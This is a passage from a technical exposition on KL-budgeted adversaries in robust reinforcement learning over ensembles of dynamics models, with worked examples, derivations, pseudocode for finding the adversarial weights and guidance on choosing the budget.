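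However, a rectangular adversary can combine the models in ways that no real system could. On the staircase, it can put 0.7 on "heavy" whenever the robot uses the light gait, and 0.7 on "light" whenever it uses the heavy one. The robot then climbs each stair with probability 0.3 under either gait, so the robust value is 0.09, compared with 0.5 with memory and 0.3 without in the episode-level problem. Remembering which gait worked doesn't help against the rectangular adversary, because the robot may be a different weight on the next stair.

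Liu and Xu mainly compare their set with the standard rectangular one, which is a ball around the next-state distribution itself. Both sets let the adversary choose afresh at each state and action, but they differ in what it can change. Suppose each model includes random gusts of wind. An adversary with a ball around the next-state distribution can make unfavourable gusts more common, even if the engineer knows the wind statistics exactly. An adversary that can only change the mixing weights can make some models more likely, but it can't change the distribution of gusts within a model.

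Their worked example has three possible next states and two base models with equal nominal weights. They measure distance by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. With a radius of 1/8 around the weights, the possible next-state distributions form a line segment. The smallest standard set that covers this segment has a radius of 0.1 and also contains distributions on either side of the segment that no mixture of the two models can produce. An adversary that can choose these extra distributions can push the value lower.

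Liu and Xu caution that this comparison covers particular cases and does not show that their set is always better or less conservative. They also call a direct comparison unfair, since their method assumes that the true dynamics are a mixture of known models and the standard set does not. With suitable base models, their set can reproduce the standard one. The advantage therefore comes from the engineer's knowledge of the models, and a wrong set of models would undermine it. They leave the effect of misspecified base models as an open question.

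### How much data the theory asks for

In Liu and Xu's theory, the learner has to estimate the nominal weights from N runs recorded in the nominal environment. Their algorithm is pessimistic twice over. It builds a confidence region around the estimated weights, and then takes the worst case over both that region and the ambiguity set around each point in it. For KL divergence, they bound the gap between the learned policy's robust value and the best possible one by

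c K H² C e^(β_max H) / (κ √N), times a logarithmic term.

Here c is a constant, H is the number of steps in a run, and C measures how well the recorded runs cover the states that the best robust policy visits. β_max is an upper limit on the adversary's tilt.

The exponential factor dominates the bound and has the same form as the one in the finite-ensemble theorem. With β_max = 1, it reaches 485 million for twenty steps. Each extra step multiplies it by e, so keeping the bound the same takes e², or about 7.4, times as many recorded runs, and slightly more because of the H² term. The result is an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that any algorithm needs this much data, although Liu and Xu say the factor reflects how hard robust learning with KL sets is. Their bounds for total variation and for a third divergence, χ², contain no exponential factor. The division by κ is also suspicious, because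 as κ shrinks to zero the problem turns into ordinary reinforcement learning, which shouldn't need unlimited data.

A bigger problem is that the assumption behind β_max, as written, can't hold for any positive budget. Liu and Xu require the limit to hold for every set of nominal weights, including those that put all the weight on one model. In that case no tilt produces any divergence, so the optimal tilt is infinite and no finite β_max exists. The same thing happens at any state where all the models predict the same value. The adversary can't gain anything in these cases, so a more careful proof could perhaps treat them separately.

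The experiments don't test a binding KL limit either. Liu and Xu used a problem with five states, three steps and three base models, and learned from 500 recorded runs. Changing the first-step dynamics sharply reduced the returns of non-robust policies, and all the robust policies did better under large changes. The KL budgets were 5 and 10 nats. In the main setting the nominal weights were 0, 0.9 and 0.1, so moving all the weight onto the third model takes only log 10, or 2.3 nats. Either budget therefore let the adversary choose the worse of the second and third models. The changed environments put weight on the first model, whose nominal weight was zero, so they lay outside a KL ball of any size around the true weights. (The weights estimated from data may have given the first model a small positive share.) The results support planning for bad mixtures in general, but they provide little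 evidence about how a limited KL budget behaves. Liu and Xu also acknowledge that they ran simplified versions of the algorithms, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### When the order of max and min matters

In the episode-level objective, the adversary chooses the weights w after the policy is fixed. If the adversary chose first, the policy could adapt to the weights, so the value would be at least as high. The two orders give the same value if the objective is linear in w and concave in the policy, the policy set and the weight set W are both convex, and W is closed and bounded. The conditions on the weights hold because the objective is a weighted sum and the KL limit defines a convex set, but those on the policy usually fail because expected return is not concave in a neural network's parameters. It isn't even concave in the action probabilities of a memoryless policy, as the product q₁q₂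 on the staircase shows.

On the staircase, the best memoryless policy has a robust value of 0.3. If the adversary had to commit first, it would choose equal weights, and the policy could then succeed half the time by using either gait throughout. Because of this gap, an algorithm would never converge if it alternated between finding the best memoryless policy for the current weights and finding the worst weights for the current policy. Against the light gait, the adversary puts 0.7 of the weight on "heavy". The best policy is then the heavy gait, so the adversary moves the weight back, and the cycle repeats. This happens even though the two gaits would perform equally well under equal weights.

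In finite-horizon problems with finitely many states and actions, the two orders agree if policies can have memory. Suppose the robot chooses at random among complete policies before the run starts, for example by tossing one coin and using the same gait on both stairs. The average return is then linear in the probabilities of choosing each policy, so the two orders agree. Bovy and colleagues note that in finite-horizon problems, any such random choice has an equivalent policy with memory that randomizes its actions during the run. This policy produces the same distribution of runs in every model, so the result carries over to policies with memory. Some fixed set of weights therefore exists for which the robust policy is optimal. Without memory, training isn't guaranteed to find such weights.

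### Doubt about the weights and doubt about each model

A KL limit on w covers uncertainty about which model is right, but not the possibility that all of them are somewhat wrong. Hansen and Sargent's work with a single approximating model dealt only with the possibility that the model was wrong. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) reports Levin and Williams's (2003) objection that robustness around one reference model may be illusory, because policymakers face much more uncertainty than such robustness covers.

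In a 2007 paper, *Recursive robust estimation and control without commitment*, Hansen and Sargent gave each doubt its own penalty. The first operator works inside one model. It lets the adversary distort the model's next-state distribution at a cost proportional to the KL divergence:

Rₖ = −(1/η) log E[exp(−η V(s′))], with s′ drawn from pₖ(·|s, a).

The second works across models and distorts their current probabilities bₖ:

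R = −(1/β) log Σₖ bₖ exp(−β Rₖ).

A larger η means more doubt about each model's predictions, and a larger β means more doubt about the probabilities assigned to the models. As η approaches zero, Rₖ becomes the ordinary expected value, leaving only doubt about which model is right.

Using two settings, β and η, can separate the risk of gusts from the risk of a wrong model. In the earlier comparison of two policies that fall equally often, suppose there are two equally likely models, each policy falls half the time on average, and staying upright earns 1. With β = 1 and η close to zero, the policy that falls because of gusts is worth 0.5, and the one that always falls under one model is worth 0.38. With both set to 1, both policies are worth 0.38. When η = β, the two formulas reduce to a single tilt of the averaged model p̄, which no longer separates the two risks.

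Hansen and Sargent also keep track of evidence. *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) describes their 2007 approach as perturbing the *filter*, the running estimate of whatever the decision maker can't observe, which in an ensemble is the current probability of each model. In the ten-step example, a tilt that lowers the weight on model A to 0.3 gives an expected return of 3, as in the episode-level mixture, because surviving the first step rules out B and no later tilt can make its probability positive again. The objective again has a Bellman equation, provided the state includes the model probabilities. This is easy with two models but much harder with 32, because the value function then has 31 extra continuous inputs.

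RAPO also has two adversaries, one with a budget for changing the model weights and one with a budget for changing individual transitions. In practice, the second adversary also changes the model weights, but separately at each state and action. This is because Kim and Sreenath's transition adversary only reweights next states drawn from the ensemble, and with a finite KL penalty it cannot distort the prediction of a single deterministic simulator. The resulting set is the same kind as Liu and Xu's, centred on the episode-level weights. RAPO therefore covers uncertainty about which simulator is right, both for the whole ensemble and at every step, but has no separate allowance for errors that all the simulators share.

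## Computing the adversarial weights

For a fixed policy, the adversary chooses only K weights, one per model, using the models' scores hₖ. RAPO estimates these scores with its critic, so they are noisy. The example here uses exact expected returns instead to make the calculation easier to follow. Suppose there are four equally likely models and two candidate policies.

| Policy | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Average |
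|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 | 70 | 20 | 70 |
| B | 75 | 70 | 65 | 50 | 65 |

Policy A is better on average but does badly under model 4. Whether it is also better against the adversary depends on the KL budget κ.

### From the budget to exponential weights

The adversary's problem is to minimise Σₖ wₖhₖ, subject to Σₖ wₖ log(wₖ/ρₖ) ≤ κ and Σₖ wₖ = 1. The objective is linear and the allowed weights form a convex set, so any local minimum is also the global one. The standard method is to form a *Lagrangian*, which adds each constraint to the objective with a multiplier in front:

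L = Σₖ wₖhₖ + λ(Σₖ wₖ log(wₖ/ρₖ) − κ) + μ(Σₖ wₖ − 1).

The multiplier λ ≥ 0 acts as a price on divergence, in points of return per nat, and μ makes the weights add up to 1. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each wₖ is zero:

hₖ + λ(log(wₖ/ρₖ) + 1) + μ = 0.

Solving for wₖ gives ρₖ exp(−hₖ/λ) times a factor that is the same for every model. That factor only rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. With the tilt β defined as 1/λ, the solution is

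wₖ = ρₖ exp(−βhₖ) / Z(β), where Z(β) = Σⱼ ρⱼ exp(−βhⱼ).

The derivation needs no separate constraint to keep the weights nonnegative, because an exponential is always positive. Kim and Sreenath call the result Boltzmann reweighting, after the distribution in physics that has the same form, with energy in place of the score. The formula is the same whatever the adversary reweights. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Smirnova, Dohmatob and Mary, 2019) derives it for an adversary that changes the probabilities of the policy's actions but not the dynamics.

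The weights depend only on differences between scores, because adding a constant to every score multiplies the numerator and Z by the same amount. For policy A with a budget of 0.1 nats, the tilt is about 0.01355. At that tilt, a model that scores 51 points below another has its weight doubled relative to the other's.

### Finding the tilt

The formula leaves one unknown, β. Let m(β) be the average score under the tilted weights and D(β) their divergence from the prior. Since log(wₖ/ρₖ) = −βhₖ − log Z(β),

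D(β) = −β m(β) − log Z(β).

The derivative of log Z is −m, and the derivative of m is minus the variance of the scores under the tilted weights. The two terms in m cancel, which leaves

D′(β) = β Varβ(h).

This is positive for every β > 0 unless all the scores are equal. The divergence therefore rises from zero as the tilt increases, so at most one tilt makes it equal to the budget, and a simple search will find that tilt if it exists.

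Putting the exponential weights back into the Lagrangian gives the *dual*, a function of β alone:

Φ(β) = −(1/β) log Z(β) − κ/β.

Kim and Sreenath bound the finite-ensemble error of this function. Its derivative is (κ − D(β))/β², so it rises while D(β) is below κ, falls once D(β) exceeds κ, and peaks where the two are equal. The prior has zero divergence from itself, so it lies strictly within the KL limit whenever κ is positive. For a convex problem, this guarantees that the maximum of Φ equals the adversary's minimum.

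The dual also simplifies policy optimisation by replacing the inner minimum over K weights with a maximum over one number, the tilt. The objective is then a single maximisation over the policy and the tilt. Hu and Hong (2013), in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use this kind of reduction to turn a min-max problem into one convex minimisation. The problem isn't convex with a neural network policy, but the step for the tilt is just as easy.

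Beyond its peak, the dual becomes convex in the tilt β as it flattens out towards the lowest score, so Kim and Sreenath are wrong to state that it is strictly concave. The dual is concave in λ = 1/β, which makes λ a better variable for a general-purpose optimiser to search over. Liu and Xu search over λ between 0 and H/κ with the Nelder-Mead method, a derivative-free heuristic. The upper limit works because their values lie between 0 and H, so any λ above H/κ would make the dual negative, which is lower than any possible answer.

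Bisection on D(β) is simpler still:

```
weights(β):
    u[k] = ρ[k] · exp(−β · (h[k] − min h))   for every k
    return u / sum(u)

solve(ρ, h, κ):
    if κ = 0 or all scores are equal: return ρ
    worst = the models whose score equals min h
    if κ ≥ log(1 / total prior weight of worst):
        return ρ restricted to worst, rescaled to add up to 1
    low = 0
    high = 1 / (max h − min h)
    while D(weights(high) ‖ ρ) < κ: high = 2 · high
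    repeat 40 times:
        mid = (low + high) / 2
        if D(weights(mid) ‖ ρ) < κ: low = mid
        else: high = mid
    return weights(low)
```

Subtracting the lowest score leaves the weights unchanged. Without this step, exp(−βhₖ) can round to zero for every model when returns are in the thousands, and the code would then divide zero by zero. Returning the weights at `low` keeps them within the budget.

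For policy A and κ = 0.1, the search starts with `high` at 1/80 = 0.0125, where the divergence is only 0.085. Doubling it to 0.025 gives 0.334, so the answer lies below that. The first four midpoints are 0.0125, 0.01875, 0.0156 and 0.0141, with divergences of 0.085, 0.193, 0.134 and 0.108, and the search settles at 0.01355. The weights there are 0.1515, 0.1734, 0.2274 and 0.4477. Their divergence from the prior is

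−0.0759 − 0.0634 − 0.0215 + 0.2609 ≈ 0.100 nats,

and the average return is

15.15 + 15.61 + 15.92 + 8.95 ≈ 55.6.

The same procedure gives the other rows of this table.

| KL budget (nats) | Tilt for A | Weights against A (rounded) | Robust value of A | Robust value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 70 | 65 |
| 0.1 | 0.0135 | 0.15, 0.17, 0.23, 0.45 | 55.6 | 60.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.0315 | 0.06, 0.08, 0.15, 0.72 | 37.5 | 55.2 |
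| log 4 ≈ 1.386 or more | no finite tilt | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 20 | 50 |

The two policies swap places at about 0.026 nats. Below that A has the higher robust value, and above it B does.

The multiplier λ is the rate at which the robust value falls as the budget κ grows. At κ = 0.1 it is 1/0.01355, or about 74 points per nat, so adding 0.01 nats to the budget would lower policy A's robust value by roughly 0.7 points. At κ = 0.5, λ falls to about 32 points per nat.

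A rough value of the tilt β is often good enough, because Φ has zero slope at its peak and a small error in β changes Φ only in proportion to the square of the error. Kim and Sreenath use this to justify predicting their transition adversary's tilt with a neural network, since solving for it at every state and action would be slow. For policy A at κ = 0.1, the optimal tilt is 0.01355, which gives Φ = 55.6. Tilts of 0.01 and 0.02 still give 54.9 and 54.5.

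Two bounds on the true robust value provide a check on the answer. Φ never exceeds this value at any tilt, and the average return under any weights within the budget is never below it. At β = 0.01 the bounds are 54.9 and 59.6, and they meet at the correct tilt. Kim and Sreenath recommend monitoring the gap between them during training. Comparing results with a separate solver can also test the code. *Conic Reformulations for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization and Applications* (2020) rewrites KL-limited problems with *exponential cones*, a type of constraint that some standard optimisation software accepts directly.

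### A shortcut for small budgets

When the budget is small, the prior mean and variance of the scores are enough to estimate the robust value. Call them h̄ and σ². Expanding the logarithm for small β gives

−(1/β) log Z(β) ≈ h̄ − βσ²/2,

and so Φ(β) ≈ h̄ − βσ²/2 − κ/β. The right-hand side is largest at β = √(2κ)/σ, which gives

robust value ≈ h̄ − √(2κσ²).

*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) proves that this formula for the tilt becomes exact as the budget approaches zero, and also proves a version for other smooth divergences.

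Policy A's variance is (30² + 20² + 0² + 50²)/4 = 950. At κ = 0.1 the estimate is 70 − √190, or 56.2, and the exact value is 55.6. At κ = 0.5 the estimate is 39.2 and the exact value is 37.5. At κ = log 4 the estimate is 18.7, which is impossible because no model returns less than 20. Policy B's variance is 87.5, and its estimate at κ = 0.1 is 60.8, compared with an exact value of 60.7. The estimate therefore ranks the two policies correctly at κ = 0.1. It also provides a good starting point for bisection or Newton's method. For policy A at κ = 0.1, the estimated tilt is 0.0145, and one Newton step from there gives 0.01358.

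Because of the square root, the robust value falls fastest per nat when the budget is small. The first 0.01 nats lower policy A's robust value by 4.4 points, and the next 0.09 nats lower it by another 9.9.

Unlike the exact solution, the shortcut treats models on which a policy does unusually well the same as those on which it does unusually badly. A policy that returned 40, 50, 70 and 120 would have the same mean and variance as A, and so the same estimate of 56.2 at κ = 0.1. Its exact robust value is higher, at 57.2, because its outlier is a model on which it does well, while A's exact value is below the estimate because A does badly on its outlier.

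If the scores follow a normal distribution, the divergence is exactly β²σ²/2 at any budget, because tilting shifts the mean by βσ² and leaves the variance unchanged. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) derives the corresponding multiplier, σ/√(2κ), for linear losses under a normal reference distribution. The scores of a real ensemble are not exactly normal, since they have a minimum and a normal distribution is unbounded below.

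Smirnova and colleagues use the variance term because, with continuous actions, Z is an integral over all possible actions and is too hard to calculate exactly. They replace its logarithm with the mean and a variance correction, and build the correction into the reward. In 100 test runs on each of two simulated robots, the standard deviation of return was 76% and 78% lower than with the ordinary algorithm, with no significant change in average return. But their adversary only perturbs actions, so the result doesn't show that the approximation protects a policy against wrong dynamics.

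### Why the divergence has a ceiling

With finitely many models, the weights concentrate on the worst model as β grows, and D(β) approaches log(1/ρ) for that model, which is log 4, or 1.386 nats, in the example. Once κ reaches this limit, the adversary can put all its weight on the worst model. Above the limit, no β satisfies D(β) = κ, and the multiplier λ is zero because a larger budget changes nothing. *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention* (2026), which applies the same kind of adversary to a decision maker's prior beliefs, accordingly gives its formula for the worst case only when the multiplier is positive.

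The ceiling depends on the prior weight of the worst model. If that weight is 0.01 instead of 0.25, the ceiling is 4.6 nats. If two of the four models tie for worst under a uniform prior, the adversary can split its weight between them, and the ceiling drops to log 2, or 0.693 nats. With an uneven prior, the ceiling can also change during training, since the policy may improve on one model and leave another as the worst.

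Kim and Sreenath's appendix gets this wrong. It describes D(β) as unbounded unless all the scores coincide, and concludes that every positive κ has exactly one matching tilt. For finite K, a short calculation rules this out:

D(w‖ρ) = Σₖ wₖ log wₖ + Σₖ wₖ log(1/ρₖ) ≤ log(1/ρ_min),

where ρ_min is the smallest prior weight. The first sum is never positive, and the second is an average of numbers no larger than log(1/ρ_min). The claim also conflicts with another part of the same paper, where Kim and Sreenath correctly calculate that putting all the weight on the worst of m equally likely samples takes log m nats. It can be true for a continuous range of models, in which the worst score may have zero prior probability.

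The pseudocode handles a κ above the ceiling better than the appendix does. It searches for a tilt at which the divergence is approximately κ or, if there is none, the largest tilt that keeps the divergence within κ. When κ is above the ceiling, every tilt keeps the divergence within κ, so there is no largest one, and a program will return the upper end of its search range. If that upper end is high enough, nearly all the weight is on the worst model and the answer is accurate enough in practice.

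The upper end the search needs depends on the units of the scores. With policy A's returns, an upper end of 1 leaves models 1 to 3 with almost no weight. If the same returns are divided by 100, that upper end stops the search at weights of 0.18, 0.19, 0.24 and 0.39. The divergence is then only 0.053 nats, so the adversary couldn't use up even a budget of 0.1. The pseudocode above avoids both problems by testing for the ceiling first and scaling its starting range to the spread of the scores.

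### A budget or a fixed penalty

The alternative to a budget is a fixed penalty on divergence, as in Hansen and Sargent's work. The adversary then minimises

Σₖ wₖhₖ + (1/β) D(w‖ρ)

with β fixed in advance. The weights have the same exponential form, and the minimum is −(1/β) log Z(β), which is the dual without its κ/β term. This version needs no search and has no trouble with the ceiling. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* describes a line of work in control theory that uses it. There, the adversary distorts the random noise in a system, and the baseline is Gaussian. *Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure* (2026) points out that the penalised adversary only changes the relative weights of existing data points and never adds new ones. A penalty is therefore no better than a budget at covering dynamics that the ensemble leaves out.

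For any single policy and any budget below the ceiling, some fixed penalty gives the same weights as the budget, but the two sets of weights no longer match when the policy changes. Suppose training improves policy A until its returns are 73, 72, 70 and 65, which keeps the average at 70 but makes every gap ten times smaller. With a budget of 0.1 nats, the tilt becomes ten times larger, so each product of tilt and gap stays the same. The weights therefore don't change, and model 4 still gets 0.45. If the tilt is instead fixed at 0.01355, the weights return almost to the prior, at 0.24, 0.24, 0.25 and 0.27, and the divergence falls to about 0.0009 nats.

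An adversary with a KL budget therefore uses all of it, even when there is little to gain. If the four returns differed only in the third decimal place, it would still give model 4 almost half the weight. This barely lowers the robust value, which drops by a fraction of the gap, but it does affect training because the weights determine which models the policy learns from. Gaps that small may be only estimation error.

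A fixed penalty has the opposite weakness because its strength depends on the scale of the rewards. If an engineer multiplies every reward by ten and leaves the tilt at 0.01355, the weight on policy A's worst model rises from 0.45 to 0.999. The same can happen gradually during training if a policy's returns start near zero and grow into the thousands, so that the penalty has little effect at first and ends up close to a pure worst case. With a budget, the engineer still has to choose κ but doesn't have to retune it when the units of reward change.

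The two versions also compare policies differently. With the tilt fixed at 0.01355, the adversary's penalised minimum is 63.0 for policy A and 64.4 for policy B. B is still better, but by 1.4 points rather than the 5 points under a KL budget of 0.1. The adversary uses 0.1 nats against A and only 0.008 against B, because B's returns are so close together that more distortion would reduce the expected return by less than it would add to the penalty.

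For any weights w, the policy's average return is at least the penalised minimum minus D(w‖ρ)/β, so the guarantee weakens as w moves away from the prior ρ. For policy A, this lower bound is 63.0 − 73.8 D(w‖ρ). At 0.1 nats it is 55.6, the same as the robust value under the budget.

Kim and Sreenath's transition adversary mixes the two versions. In the main text, its value estimate includes the term that corresponds to −κ/β. In the longer pseudocode in their appendix, the tilt still has to meet a budget, but the value estimate leaves that term out. The same omission for policy A would give 63.0 instead of 55.6. The omission can also affect the choice between actions, because the missing term grows with the spread of the scores. Without it, actions with uncertain outcomes look better than the budget implies.

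## Choosing the KL budget

An engineer must choose κ before the adversary's weights can be computed from the scores. Kim and Sreenath test four ensemble sizes but give no numerical value for κ and do not compare different budgets. The engineer therefore has to derive a value from something else, such as how much average return they are willing to give up or how much data is behind the prior.

### What the budget buys and costs

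A larger κ protects the policy against more weights but lowers the return that the robust value guarantees.

*Pinsker's inequality* limits how much lower it can be. The inequality states that the total variation distance between two distributions is at most √(D/2), where D is their KL divergence. Changing the weights can change an average by at most the range of the returns times that distance, so

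average under the prior − robust value ≤ (highest return − lowest return) × √(κ/2).

Policy A in the four-model example has returns between 20 and 100. At κ = 0.1, the bound on the drop in return is 17.9 points, and the actual drop is 14.4. At κ = 2, the bound equals the whole range, so it is no longer informative.

The bound also limits how much average return robust training can lose. Suppose policy A has the highest average return under the prior. The best robust policy has a robust value at least as high as A's, and its average return is at least its robust value. If training finds that policy, replacing A with it therefore lowers average return by at most 17.9 points at κ = 0.1. Switching to policy B lowers it by only 5.

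Solving the bound for κ gives a way to set the budget. If the policy with the best average has returns spread over R points, and the engineer can accept an average loss of L points, then κ = 2(L/R)² is safe. For L = 10 and R = 80, this is 0.031 nats. The rule is cautious because the actual loss is usually well below the bound.

### Counting the models that remain

With a uniform prior, D(w‖ρ) equals log K minus the entropy of the weights. The exponential of the entropy is the *effective number of models*. It is K when the weights are equal and 1 when a single model has all the weight. An adversary that uses its whole budget leaves

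effective number = K exp(−κ).

With K = 16 models and a KL budget of κ = 0.5 nats, the effective number of models, K·exp(−κ), is about 9.7. To keep n effective models, the engineer sets κ = log(K/n), so keeping 4 of 16 requires a budget of about 1.39 nats.

The effective number of models can understate how much weight the adversary can put on one model. With 16 equally likely models, a budget of 0.5 nats corresponds to an effective number of 9.7, but if one model is worst and the other fifteen tie, the adversary can put 41% of the weight on the worst one. The table gives both numbers, along with the Pinsker bound.

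| KL budget (nats) | Effective models | Highest possible weight on one model | Pinsker bound, as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15.8 | 10% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 14.5 | 20% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 9.7 | 41% | 50% |
| 1 | 5.9 | 59% | 71% |
| 2 | 2.2 | 86% | 100% |

The count treats near-duplicates as separate models, so sixteen models that form eight almost identical pairs contain less variety than the table suggests. It also needs a uniform prior. For any other prior, the engineer can pick a group of models with total prior weight p and decide the highest weight q that the adversary may give it. The budget that allows this is

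κ = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Raising a region's weight from 5% under the prior to 50% takes a KL budget of 0.83 nats. A budget of 0.1 nats can raise it only to 17%.

### Setting a confidence level

Finance has a measure with the same formula as the robust value. Ahmadi-Javid (2012), in *Entropic Value-at-Risk*, introduced it and noted its close relation to KL divergence. For a loss equal to minus the score, the entropic value at risk (EVaR) at level α is the minimum over β > 0 of

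(1/β) log(Z(β)/α),

where Z(β) is the prior average of exp(−βh), as before. Reversing the sign turns this into the maximum of −(1/β) log Z(β) + (1/β) log α. That is the adversary's dual with κ = −log α, so the robust value is minus the EVaR of the loss. A level of 0.5 corresponds to 0.69 nats, and a budget of 0.5 nats to a level of 0.61.

A model drawn from the prior scores below the robust value with probability at most the level α. This follows from Chernoff's inequality, which bounds the probability of a score below v by exp(βv) Z(β). Substituting the dual value for v gives exp(−κ), which equals α.

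Conventional confidence levels need large budgets. A 5% level requires 3.0 nats, which is at or above the ceiling when there are 20 or fewer equally likely models, so the adversary picks the worst model. Small budgets give very weak confidence guarantees. At κ = 0.1, the probability of a score below the robust value could be as high as 90%, although for policy A it is only 25%. The guarantee applies to models drawn from the prior, so it also depends on the prior being right.

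The robust value at level α can be lower than the average over the worst α of the prior, known as *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), but never higher. *Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk* (Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti, 2017) describes EVaR as an upper bound on CVaR for losses, which becomes a lower bound for returns. The bound holds because a CVaR adversary can multiply each model's prior weight by at most 1/α. The log ratio of new to old weight therefore never exceeds κ, and neither does its average, the KL divergence. A KL adversary can choose all of those weights and others besides. For policy A at κ = 0.5, the average over the worst 61% of the prior is 52.9, and the robust value is 37.5.

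### Using the amount of data behind the prior

Suppose a company has robots of four types, each with its own dynamics model. An engineer inspects N robots at random and uses the share of each type in the sample as the prior. The engineer can then set the KL budget large enough to cover the sampling error in those shares.

If w* is the list of true shares, 2N D(ρ‖w*) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. With K = 4, the 95% quantile is 7.81, so 50 inspections give a radius of

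7.81/(2 × 50) ≈ 0.078 nats.

The approximation assumes that the inspections are independent, that the engineer can identify each robot's type, and that every type is common enough to appear several times. With 16 types the same formula gives 0.25 nats, but 50 inspections would find an average of only about three robots per type, too few for the approximation to be reliable. The radius shrinks in proportion to 1/N and covers only errors in the shares, not a type that is missing from the ensemble.

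The chi-square result puts the observed shares first in the KL divergence, as in the likelihood-based sets of Nilim and El Ghaoui, while the KL budget puts the adversary's weights first. When the two distributions are close, the two divergences are nearly equal, so the same radius works for both. They can differ greatly when a type never appears in the sample. Taken at face value, the likelihood formula would allow that type a true share of up to 7.5%, but the KL budget prevents the adversary from giving it any weight because its prior weight is zero. Adding half a robot to each count before computing the shares avoids the zero prior weight.

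A smaller radius is enough for a lower confidence limit on a single policy fixed in advance. The small-budget formula puts the robust value at about h̄ − √(2κσ²), where h̄ and σ² are the prior mean and variance of the scores. With N inspections, setting κ = z²/(2N) turns this into h̄ − zσ/√N, the usual one-sided confidence limit. For 95% confidence z is 1.645, so 50 inspections give a radius of 0.027 nats. But training chooses the policy using the same estimated shares, so it tends to favour policies that sampling error makes look good. The larger radius allows for this because it covers every policy at once.

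### Asking whether data could expose the adversary

Hansen and Sargent measure how hard it is to tell the adversary's model from the approximating one with a *detection-error probability*. An observer sees N observations and picks whichever of the two models makes them more likely. The detection-error probability is the average of the observer's error rate when the first model is true and the error rate when the second is true. This probability is 50% when the models are identical and falls towards zero as they become easier to tell apart.

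The same test works on ensemble weights. For example, adversarial weights of (0.3, 0.7) have a KL divergence of 0.0823 nats from a prior of (0.5, 0.5). If the observer can see which model generated each episode, the error probability is 26% after ten episodes, so the adversary's weights are still plausible, but it falls to 7% after fifty.

For small divergences, the budget that gives a chosen error probability is approximately

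κ = 2z²/N,

where z is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with that probability. An error probability of 10% has z = 1.28, which gives 0.066 nats for 50 episodes. An error probability of 20% gives 0.028. In reality the observer sees states and actions, not the model's identity, so detection is harder and a somewhat larger budget would pass the same test.

N must count draws of the model. A single robot with a fixed mass is one draw, however many transitions it records. Setting N to 1,000 because the robot recorded 1,000 transitions would give a budget of 0.0033 nats, and the adversary could barely change the weights. Those transitions are evidence about which model is right, so they should be used to update the prior by Bayes' rule. The detection test suits a fleet, or a system whose dynamics change between episodes, but it places almost no limit on κ for a single robot whose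 mass is fixed.

### Sweeping over budgets

The most direct way to choose the budget is to train policies at several budgets and test them on validation models, which should be separate from both the training ensemble and the final tests. The engineer then plots the average return against the worst return for each budget.

We can illustrate such a plot by adding a cautious policy C, with a return of 55 under every model, to the four-model example. To keep the example small, we use the same four models for validation. If training always found the best of the three policies, a sweep over six budgets would give these results.

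| KL budgets (nats) | Policy | Average return | Worst return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.01 | A | 70 | 20 |
| 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3 | B | 65 | 50 |
| 1 | C | 55 | 55 |

Going from A to B lowers the average return by 5 points and raises the worst-case return by 30, while going from B to C lowers the average by another 10 and raises the worst case by only 5. Most people would stop at B, which any budget between about 0.026 and 0.52 nats produces. Since the useful range can span a factor of twenty, it makes sense to space the budgets by a constant factor, as here, rather than a constant amount.

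A sweep of six budgets with five seeds each takes 30 training runs. Kim and Sreenath report that every run in their ensemble-size test finished within 45 minutes, so the sweep would take less than a day on similar hardware. Random variation between seeds makes it hard to distinguish budgets with similar returns. With a standard deviation of 0.05 in normalised return, which is typical of their results, the difference between two five-seed averages has a standard error of about 0.03, so differences of less than 0.06 could easily be chance.

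### Signs that the budget is wrong

The KL divergence of the weights is a poor warning sign because the adversary uses its whole budget at every update, unless the divergence reaches its ceiling. The effective number of models, the largest weight and the average return are more useful. RAPO's training loop logs the entropy of the weights, which gives the effective number directly.

When κ is too small, the weights stay close to the prior and training differs little from domain randomization. With 16 models and a budget of 0.01 nats, no model can get more than 10% of the weight. If the return on the worst model is no better than in a run with κ = 0, the budget is probably too small, or the policy network cannot do any better on that model.

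When κ is too large, one model keeps most of the weight for many updates and the average return falls. The weights may also jump from model to model, because each update improves the policy on the current worst model but makes it worse on another. Noisy scores can cause the same jumps even when κ is moderate, so recomputing the scores on a fresh batch of states is worth trying before lowering κ.

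A dominant model can also mean there is a problem with the ensemble. Suppose one simulator has motors too weak to hold the robot up. Every policy scores badly there, so the adversary keeps putting weight on a model from which the policy can learn almost nothing. Lowering κ limits the damage, but removing the model or cutting its prior weight is better. *Variational Adversarial Training Towards Policies with Improved Robustness* (2025) calls the general problem over-pessimism, which arises when the set of adversaries includes implausible scenarios. It also describes the opposite error, over-optimism, which can arise because the worst case is hard to compute, and reports that the two errors do not cancel each other out. This is a reason not to raise κ to make up for missing models.

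### RAPO's second budget

RAPO's transition adversary has its own KL budget, ε, and its own tilt, η. A neural network called AdvNet predicts η at each state and action.

Kim and Sreenath use ε for the limit on divergence at a single step in their algorithm, but for the limit over a whole run in their theory of how the budgets combine. By their conversion, a limit of δ per step allows at most δ/(1 − γ) per run. With γ = 0.99, setting both κ and ε to 0.1 in the code would allow 0.1 nats of change to the model weights and up to 10 nats of change within a run. This conversion discounts later steps, as if each step had a 1% chance of ending the run. If a run always lasts 1,000 steps, the total could reach 100 nats.

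They also bound the loss from ε, again with Pinsker's inequality. For rewards between 0 and 1, the value at any state falls by at most

γ√(2ε)/(1 − γ)².

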